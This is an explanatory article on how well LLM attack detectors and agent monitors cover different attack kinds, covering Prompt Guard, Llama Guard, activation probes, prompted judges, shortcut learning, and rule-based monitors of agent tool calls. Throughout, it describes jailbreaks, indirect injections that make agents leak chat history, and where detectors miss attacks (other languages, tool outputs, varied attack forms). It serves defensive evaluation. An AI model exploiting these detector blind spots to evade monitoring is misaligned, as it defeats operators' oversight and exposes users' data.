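# Detector coverage as a vector: performance on known templates, new attack families, other languages and modalities, unfamiliar reasoning and shifted domains

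## What is a detector's coverage, and why is one number not enough to state it?

In language model security, a detector is a program that examines a model's prompts, its answers, or a record of its actions, and flags anything that looks like an attack or harmful content. The surrounding software then blocks the flagged item or passes it to a person. Companies use detectors because people keep finding prompts that get safety-trained models to do what they should refuse.

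Such a prompt is a jailbreak. A typical one asks the model to play a character who has no rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that competes with the ones the model should follow. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page. Injections do the most damage when they target agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a browser or a mail account, because a hijacked agent can send out private data or run commands.

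A detector's coverage is its set of success rates, one for each kind of attack. Developers seldom publish it in that form. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that most evaluations of prompt-injection detectors report a single figure, on test inputs from the same sources as the training data. A single figure can hide large differences between kinds of attack. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran nine kinds of jailbreak against the first version of Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta. It caught all 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks from the web but none of the 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali. It also caught only 6% of the prompts from DrAttack, a method that breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Its average over the nine kinds was about 40%, and none of the nine rates was within 17 points of that average.

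### What each type of detector reads

Wang and colleagues sort jailbreak detectors by method (written rules, trained classifiers or a second language model) and by when they act (before the model receives the prompt, during its computation or after it answers). Both affect coverage, since a detector cannot react to something it never receives.

The simplest detector is a string rule, which searches text for a fixed sequence of characters. The testing tool garak has one called dan.DAN, after a well-known jailbreak that asks the model to become a character named DAN. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the rule searches the model's response for the marker "[DAN]". It misses harmful answers without that marker, which the documentation treats as a gap in the rule's coverage rather than a malfunction.

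Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the classifier in the Bengali test, is a fine-tuned text classifier, which is a small pretrained language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, and it reads user prompts and untrusted text such as web pages. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, explain that Meta deliberately narrowed its task. The first Prompt Guard was also meant to detect attempts to redirect an agent's goals, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.

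Guard models are larger detectors, made by fine-tuning language models to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, reads a conversation between a user and an assistant and assigns unsafe content to a category of harm.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt, instead of the text itself. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained one on 4,096 such numbers, taken from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message. Anyone who can reach a model only through a company's online interface cannot attach a probe to it, because the interface does not expose the activations.

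A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with an instruction to classify the text that follows. It accepts any input that can be written as text. Fomin prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer "safe" or "unsafe", using four wordings of the instruction. Depending on the wording, the share of indirect injections the judge caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the share of harmless prompts it flagged ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

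Finally, monitors of action records follow an agent through a whole task. AlignmentCheck, which Meta distributes with Prompt Guard 2, uses a language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and tool calls still match the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a review site. An attacker has hidden an instruction there to send the user's chat history to an outside address. Prompt Guard 2 may recognise the wording of the instruction. If it does not, AlignmentCheck may still detect the attack when the agent stops planning the trip and starts to summarise the chat.

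### Thresholds, false alarms and rare attacks

Most of these detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

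When a detector has more than two outcomes, the evaluator has to decide which ones count as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a detector that can also refer a case to a person. On the same run, its recall is either 94.77% or 0.80%, and its false positive rate either 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how the evaluator counts referrals.

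The AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates ranking quality from the allow-or-block decision that real software has to make at one threshold, and Meta's figures support this separation. On Meta's private English test set, Chennabasappa and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.98 for the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2. With each model's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one caught 97.5%.

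Operators also need to know how many of the alarms are real. That share is the precision, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Write p for prevalence and take N inputs. There are p·N attacks, of which the detector flags p·N·TPR. There are (1 − p)·N harmless inputs, of which it flags (1 − p)·N·FPR. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms, N cancels:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

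Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. It flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 297 of the 9,900 harmless inputs, so its precision is 90/387, or 23%. On a test set where half the inputs are attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 97%.

Prevalence is usually low. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a false positive rate of 1% because a system that screens every tool output meets far more harmless outputs than injected ones. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) calculates the precision of GPT-4.1 as a judge of hidden manipulation in model answers, and finds that it collapses by the time prevalence falls to 5%.

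A detector's precision also depends on which harmless inputs it is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of inputs are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision rises to 11.7% if the harmless inputs are all ordinary ones and drops to 3.9% if they are all hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look like attacks.

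Most evaluations of prompt-injection detectors use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so their scores also depend on the test set. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test data flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They had chosen these prompts from public collections to provoke false alarms, so the result does not estimate how often an average user would get them. The result would still matter a good deal to a company whose customers are security engineers.

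### The coverage vector

A slice is one defined kind of input, for example role-play jailbreaks in English text. With the attack slices numbered from 1 to K and the threshold fixed, r_k is the probability that an attack drawn from slice k scores above the threshold. The coverage vector is the list r_1, r_2, …, r_K, together with the false positive rates at the same threshold. Shire and Kim's security prompts show why it is usually worth stating more than one false positive rate.

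Overall recall is a weighted average of the entries:

overall recall = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_K·r_K

Here w_k is the share of all attacks that belong to slice k, so the weights add up to 1. On a benchmark, the sizes of the collected datasets determine the weights. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested fourteen guard models on 79,331 prompts, 43,393 of them unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest overall recall, 84.0%. Its recall was 100% on HarmBench prompts and 54.6% on StrongREJECT prompts, although both datasets are collections of requests that a model should refuse. StrongREJECT supplied 154 prompts, less than 0.4% of the unsafe total, so if Qwen Guard had missed all of them, its overall recall would have fallen by only 0.2 points.

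An entry of the vector can be unsatisfactory in three ways, and published tables do not always keep them apart.

- It can be low. Somebody has tested the slice, and the detector misses many of the attacks. DrAttack and the first Prompt Guard are an example.
- It can be unmeasured. The detector accepts such inputs but nobody has tested it on them. Shire and Kim restricted their benchmark to single English messages, so it leaves the entries for longer conversations and for every other language open. Those entries might be high.
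- It can be undefined, because the detector has no way to take the input in. A text classifier has no recall on speech until something transcribes the speech.

An undefined entry helps an attacker as much as a zero does, but the difference matters when comparing detectors, because changing the threshold may improve a zero but not an undefined entry.

### Two detectors compared by kind of attack

Fomin ran Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 on the same collection of about 105,000 prompts from public datasets and reported recall separately for each category of attack. (The rest of the study, on why detectors do worse on datasets they have not seen, belongs to the next section.)

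| Kind of input | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Extraction attacks | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Mixed sets | 54.5% | 38.8% |
| Attacks through agent tools | undefined | undefined |
| Harmless prompts flagged (false positive rate) | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The harmful requests ask directly for dangerous content. The extraction attacks try to get a model to reveal a secret password. The mixed sets are four public collections, each combining several types of attack with harmless prompts.

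Which detector has the higher overall recall depends on the mix of attacks. Excluding tool attacks, if the five remaining kinds are equally common, overall recall is 55.4% for Prompt Guard 2 and 41.5% for Llama Guard 3. On a public chatbot where 80% of the attacks are plain harmful requests and the other four kinds make up 5% each, Prompt Guard 2's recall is 0.8 × 36.7 + 0.05 × (48.5 + 37.3 + 100.0 + 54.5) = 41.4%, and the same sum for Llama Guard 3 is 83.4%. If the other four kinds stay equally common among themselves, Llama Guard 3 overtakes Prompt Guard 2 when harmful requests reach about 35% of attacks.

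The different false positive rates complicate this. At a prevalence of 1%, Llama Guard 3 on the public chatbot would raise about 3.6 false alarms for each true one, and Prompt Guard 2 about one. An operator with few reviewers might still prefer Prompt Guard 2, even though it catches half as much. Llama Guard 3 flags 3.0% of harmless prompts and Prompt Guard 2 flags 0.4%, so part of the difference in recall may also come from a looser threshold. Fomin compared each of them with the probe at equal false positive rates, but not with each other. Raising the probe's false positive rate from 0.4% to 3.0% increased its recall on harmful requests from 45.8% to 63.9%, and on extraction attacks from 11.5% to 54.1%. A coverage vector is therefore not much use for comparing detectors unless it includes their false positive rates.

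Some of the low entries reflect what the developers set out to build. Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to catch a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, because the request contains no jailbreak technique. Similarly, a request for a password does not fall under the kinds of harmful content that Llama Guard 3 classifies. Prompt Guard 2's 48.5% on jailbreaks is harder to explain this way. The same 86-million-parameter model caught 97.5% of attacks on Meta's own test set, which also came from sources outside the training data. The thresholds differ somewhat, and one of Fomin's two jailbreak collections is multilingual, but nobody could have predicted one figure from the other.

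The 100% on extraction attacks is also hard to interpret, because a detector could get that score by reacting to the system message alone. All 10,114 of those prompts have the same system message (the standing instruction given to the model), which mentions a secret password and forbids revealing it. No harmless prompt in the collection has that message.

Fomin took the tool attacks from InjecAgent, a dataset in which the malicious instruction arrives in a tool's response. The prompts include tool schemas, which are structured descriptions of an agent's tools and how to call them. Prompt Guard 2 cannot process these schemas, and Llama Guard 3's conversation format has no place for a tool's response. Fomin rewrote the tool information as readable text for the prompted judge, which caught 21.5% of the attacks. Whether an entry is undefined therefore depends partly on how the input is given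 to the detector. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran Prompt Guard 2 on the text of tool outputs in a different agent benchmark, AgentDojo, where it cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 7.5%. But an operator who connects Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard 3 the way Fomin did has no protection against attacks in tool responses. If these made up a fifth of all attacks and the other five kinds shared the rest equally, the two detectors would stop 44.3% and 33.2% of all attacks instead of 55.4% and 41.5%.

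### How inputs can differ, and why the slices multiply

The categories in Fomin's comparison differ mainly in attack family, meaning the way an attack works, such as role-play, encoding a request in cipher, or hiding instructions in a document. Inputs can also differ from a detector's training data in other ways. The attacker can write in another language, or the content can arrive in another modality, as an image or a recording. A model may reach a deceptive or manipulative answer by a line of reasoning unlike any in the detector's training examples. The domain can also change, for example when a company tunes a detector on chat messages and then uses it on legal contracts or source code, or when it gives its agent new tools.

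Because these directions combine, eight attack families, ten languages, three modalities and five domains make 8 × 10 × 3 × 5 = 1,200 slices, even before separating familiar from unfamiliar reasoning. Testing each slice with 100 attacks would take 120,000 attacks, and Fomin's whole collection, a large one for this field, has about 49,000. Most entries in any real coverage vector are therefore unmeasured, and the measured ones are concentrated in English text. Harsh and colleagues tested only English prompts, as did Shire and Kim, and in April 2025 Chennabasappa and colleagues still listed images and audio as future work.

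We also can't calculate a detector's recall on untested kinds of request from its recall on tested ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of ciphered requests in English and 90% of plain requests in Bengali. Its recall on ciphered requests in Bengali could still be anything from 0% to 100%, because neither test included any.

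## Why can a detector score 99% on its own benchmark and fail on another dataset?

A detector trained on labelled examples can pick up any difference between the attacks and the harmless inputs, including differences unrelated to attacking. Suppose a company builds a detector from 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 role-play jailbreaks. The emails all open with a greeting and close with a signature, and the jailbreaks have neither. The rule "flag anything that doesn't look like an email" separates the two groups perfectly and is much simpler than any rule about what a model is being asked to do.

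The usual test would not expose the problem. The developers shuffle the 2,000 examples, train on 1,600 and test on the other 400. The rule scores 100% because those 400 are also office emails and role-play jailbreaks. The company then installs the detector in an assistant that reads customers' email and helps them write fiction. The detector misses every injection hidden in an email and flags every harmless request for a pirate's dialogue. On a test set of those two kinds of input, every attack would score below every harmless input, so the AUROC would be 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

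The greeting and signature are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes an input an attack. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from them which rule was intended.

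Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. An attack detector could similarly learn to recognise which public dataset an example comes from and use that dataset's attack rate.

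### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin tested how much this matters for probes, using the same set of about 105,000 prompts as in the comparison of Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. The prompts come from 18 datasets, and 47% are malicious. Fomin merged the two password-extraction datasets for testing, which leaves 17. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so for those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

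The probes are linear. Each multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin trained them on the activations of four open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-27B, and the 4-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, until each part has served once as the test. Every part contains prompts from every sizeable dataset, so the probe has always met the source before. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

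1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as HarmBench.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in HarmBench.
4. Do the same for each of the other datasets, which takes 17 probes in all.
5. Calculate the accuracy on each dataset, and then one AUROC from all the scores together (the pooled AUROC).

The method comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how to make models work on data from new sources. Fomin applied the method to collections of attack prompts.

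| Model the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attack-harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%, though an AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than chance. The right-hand column may slightly overstate performance, because Fomin chose the layer for each model using leave-one-dataset-out results.

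Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which makes it possible to compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with accuracy on a source the probe has never met. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Familiar source | Dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
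| Mosscap | Password extraction, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Mixed injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts, so part of each gap could come from one set being easier than the other. For Mosscap, the first column uses 27,728 official test prompts and the second uses the 10,114 in the main collection. The deepset test has only 116 prompts, and its 2.5-point gap amounts to three of them. Noise of this kind is too small to explain the large gaps.

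The Enron row resembles the made-up company example. A probe wrongly flags 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data includes other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it doesn't. Without Enron, most of the remaining training email comes from two sets of injection attacks, BIPIA and LLMail, and almost all of it is malicious. A probe could easily learn to associate email with attacks. Fomin did not test this explanation separately for Enron, but it is consistent with the rise in false positives.

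Nobody could have predicted which datasets a probe would do badly on, either. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its tool attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The probe on a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, caught only 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. On LLMail, the recall of the Llama-3.1-8B probe fell from 71.4% to 29.1% when Fomin read the activations four tokens later in the prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word). No choice of layer and position was best for all the datasets.

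Results also varied widely within one kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of direct harmful requests, yet the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. When Fomin left out whole categories instead of single datasets, overall accuracy dropped by only another 2.6 points, though accuracy on harmful requests dropped by 26.5. Much of the loss therefore occurs when the dataset is new, even if the probe has trained on other attacks of the same general type.

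### What the probes may have learned

The activations clearly contain information about a prompt's source, which probes would need in order to use the source as a shortcut. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using last-layer activations and up to 96.6% using sparse-autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The one in this experiment has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at any token. Researchers use such features because each one should correspond to a single concept, whereas an individual activation usually mixes several.

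That the information exists does not mean a detector uses it. To look for signs of use, Fomin trained a detector on the sparse features and measured how much the weight of each feature depended on any single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the detector trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is the lowest ratio between them:

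r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.9 without one dataset, 2.1 without another and 0.06 without a third. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so its retention is 0.03. Nearly all of its weight came from the third dataset. A negative retention means the feature counts towards "attack" with a dataset present and towards "harmless" without it.

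Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts in the Llama detector (28%) and 22 in the Gemma detector (44%). Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were pure dataset shortcuts, which mark the format of a particular source, such as the layout of an email, and are active about as often on harmless prompts as on attacks. The other six were context-dependent. They are active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks, so they look like real signs of an attack, but their weight still drops sharply when one dataset is left out. Leaving out jayavibhav removed 97% of one feature's weight.

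These counts depend heavily on the chosen thresholds. With a retention limit of 0.3, 14% of the top Llama features are counted as shortcuts, and with a limit of 0.7, 56% are. Raising the activity ratio threshold from 1.5 to 2 changes the split between the two kinds from eight and six to thirteen and one.

A feature that detects real attacks can also have low retention. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection, and it accounts for more of the shortcut features than any other dataset. A feature that responded to attempts to obtain a password would be a good sign of an extraction attack, but it would probably lose most of its weight if Mosscap were removed. Retention doesn't distinguish such a feature from one that responds to the wording of Mosscap's system message.

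The projection experiment tested whether the two sorts of information can be separated. The Llama-3.1-8B probe reads 4,096 activations, which can be treated as a position in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets and removed them by setting every prompt's position along them to the same value. If these directions held only irrelevant information about the source, the probe should have done at least as well on datasets it wasn't trained on. Instead, its overall result fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by an average of only 0.02 points over ten trials.

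The effect on individual datasets was much larger than the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Also, 9.2% of the length of the original probe's weights lies within the 16 directions, against 0.4% for random ones. So some of what identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. This makes sense if, for example, tool responses both distinguish InjecAgent from other datasets and contain its attacks.

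### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Domain generalisation research offers several ways to make a model rely less on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven of them, the first six with Llama-3.1-8B and the last with Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall result (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
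| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder correction | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 Gemma shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The first remedy, domain-adversarial training, rewards the model for representing prompts so that their source is hard to guess. It raised the score on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9, and Fomin found no settings that both improved the overall result and were stable across training runs. The tuning was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist. These changes can be compared only loosely with the 8.4-point gap, because the gap is in AUROC and the changes appear to be in accuracy. Even so, no remedy in the table comes close to recovering what the probe loses on a new dataset.

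### How much of the fall do shortcuts explain?

Removing the 14 Llama shortcut features, a direct test of whether they cause the gap, did not improve the detector on new datasets, where its AUROC went from 0.867 to 0.866. (The main text of Fomin's paper calls this a pooled AUROC, but the appendix gives it as an average over the datasets that contain both classes.) Fomin accepts that the features are not shown to cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the missing ones. This is plausible with 131,072 features available, but it also means that the list of shortcuts does not explain the detector's failures on new datasets.

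The pooled AUROC has a different problem because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes. Suppose two probes each rank their own dataset perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. The first gives attacks 0.9 and harmless prompts 0.6, and the second gives attacks 0.5 and harmless prompts 0.1. When the scores are pooled, the second probe's attacks rank below the first probe's harmless prompts. If the groups are equally large, a quarter of the attack–harmless pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

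*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling separate tests can bias the result badly, usually downwards, and that averaging their AUROCs removes this bias. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, which deals with genetic data, traces the bias to training sets with different shares of each class. In Fomin's collection, the share of attacks in the training data ranges from about 39% when BIPIA is left out to about 52% when one of the large harmless sets is left out. The probes give both classes equal total weight in training, which should cancel most of this effect.

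Scores still seem to shift between datasets for other reasons. The best threshold was 0.01 for deepset and 0.73 for jayavibhav, even though attacks make up a similar share of the two (37% and 50%). Part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may therefore come from these shifts rather than from poorer ranking of prompts within a dataset.

Offsets cannot account for everything. On each of the six datasets that contain both classes, a single probe scores every prompt, so offsets between probes cannot affect the AUROC. It still ranges from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA (chance is 0.5). The pooled figure from ordinary cross-validation, meanwhile, is probably too high. A randomly chosen attack and a randomly chosen harmless prompt usually come from different datasets, so a probe that only recognised datasets would still put most pairs in the right order.

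A score offset is still a real failure for an operator. If attacks of a new kind all score below the threshold, they get through however well the detector ranks them among themselves. Resetting the threshold could fix this, but only for someone who already has labelled examples of the new inputs.

Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and presented the paper at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Workshop papers generally get lighter review than those in the main programme. Zenity's commercial interest would be more of a concern for the comparison with rival products than for the finding that its own probe does worse than the usual test suggests. Fomin notes that the paper's test understates the problem if the datasets were built in the same way, and that it can understate or overstate the problem if they do not resemble real traffic.

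### The same pattern in other experiments

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security* (a different group from the one behind *SoK*), found a much steeper fall with a simpler set-up. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same two datasets. On HarmBench, which was not used in training, the probes detected only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests, and probes on larger models did no better.

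A comparison with Fomin's results suggests that more varied training data helps, at least when it includes something close to the new dataset. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 15.2% or 41.7% of AdvBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probes on the same model, whose training data included HarmBench, caught 90.8%. When Fomin left both HarmBench and AdvBench out of the training data, accuracy on the two together was 44.6%.

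To look for the shortcuts directly, Wang and colleagues first replaced the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases and have no access to a language model. These reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar datasets, mostly over 95%, so a high in-domain score on this data does not require understanding harm.

Next, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had caught nearly all the originals wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content in a different sentence form, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of it. The form of a request was evidently enough to trigger the probes. The rewording may have changed more than form, since GPT-4o has its own style, but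 a probe that mainly detects harm would be unlikely to show such a large difference. The false positive rate was also high, at 40% to 80%, on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Unlike Fomin's retention scores, this experiment changes the suspected shortcut while keeping the rest of the sentence nearly the same, so it is better evidence that probes learn surface patterns. That evidence covers only plain harmful requests in English and probes with very narrow training data.

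Released products show the pattern too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen prompt-injection detectors on several benchmarks, resetting each detector's threshold for every benchmark so that it flags 1% of the harmless inputs. Score offsets between benchmarks therefore can't explain the differences in performance. PIGuard, a text classifier from 2025, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other detector. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, it caught 2.1% and came thirteenth. The fifteen detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order).

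PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attack instructions into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appears in PIGuard's data. The 95.1% is therefore a fair result by the usual standard, but the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, in the form of short prompts. The study placed all 62 in the tool outputs of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service agents. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Nine is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an instruction helped PIGuard detect it in new surroundings. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained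 on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, caught all the attacks on τ-bench and 82.2% on AgentDojo, although a search of its main sources for agent injections found no text from either benchmark. It caught only 37.7% on BIPIA.

### Judges without training examples

A prompted judge has no detector training set from which to learn shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether a request was harmful, they classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including HarmBench. The models apparently contained the information that the probes failed to use. But these were plain requests from well-known benchmarks, and the same approach was much less reliable on indirect injections.

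On those, the result depended heavily on which of Fomin's four wordings the Llama-3.1-8B judge received. These are the figures for each wording, on 10,054 prompts that mix indirect injections with harmless text:

| Instruction to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
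| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Some of this looks like a change of threshold, with the judge catching more attacks and also raising more false alarms. But naming indirect injection in the prompt led to more attacks caught and fewer false alarms, so the wording also affects how well the judge distinguishes attacks from harmless text. A fifth version of the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and on the attacks the output always ended before the model reached a usable verdict.

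The 93.0% is less impressive than it looks because, with the same wording, the judge also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. It flagged them mostly because they were emails, and an operator who tested it only on attacks would not have noticed.

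## How well do detectors catch attack families they were not trained on?

When a detector performs worse on a new dataset, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to new kinds of attack, because the formatting and harmless inputs may also be new. The effect of new attacks is easiest to work out for detectors made of fixed patterns, such as the rule that searches for "[DAN]".

Suppose attacks come in several distinct forms. The commonest makes up a share p_1 of all attacks, the next commonest p_2, and so on. If each pattern catches one form, k patterns catch at most k forms, and no k forms have a larger combined share than the k commonest. Therefore

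recall ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k

If each pattern catches only one form of attack, four patterns can catch at most 25% of attacks spread evenly across 16 forms. If the four most common forms made up 90% of attacks, four patterns could catch up to 90%. Collecting more examples of the 16 forms would not raise these limits. The developer would need more patterns, or broader ones that each catch several forms, but broader patterns can also flag more harmless inputs.

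### Fixed rules for agents

In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) uses this ceiling to explain why the same monitor can work well with one agent and hardly at all with another. The monitor checks an agent's tool calls against rules about their order. A rule might flag a money transfer that comes within five calls of a balance check. Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack runs on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o-mini agent, then ran the same attacks on agents built on eight different models.

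Zhang measures how varied the attacks are by their Shannon entropy:

H = −(p_1·log₂ p_1 + p_2·log₂ p_2 + …)

The entropy is 0 bits if every attack has the same form and 4 bits if 16 forms are equally common. These are the published figures for six of the eight models:

| Model running the agent | Entropy (bits) | Ceiling for eight rules | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
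| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

Recall fell as entropy rose, with a correlation of −0.87 across the eight models. But for most of the models, recall was far below the ceiling, the share of attacks that the best eight rules could have caught, so the ceiling can't explain the low recall. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ceiling was 79%, but Zhang's rules caught 25%. Those rules came from another model's attacks, and Zhang had switched two of them off because they flagged more than 5% of harmless runs. For Gemini, even new rules derived from its own attacks left recall at 6%, although the ceiling was 27%.

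The Gemini ceiling is also doubtful. Zhang sorted 135 attacks that the monitor had missed into seven groups of six to nine, plus 81 attacks unlike any other. The eight largest groups, counting one of the 81 as a group, contain 41% of the 135 attacks, not 27%. The 2.81-bit entropy matches seven equal groups with the 81 left out. If each of the 81 counts as its own form, the entropy is about 5.9 bits. Zhang also took the attack forms only from missed attacks, but calculating a ceiling on recall requires each form's share of all attacks.

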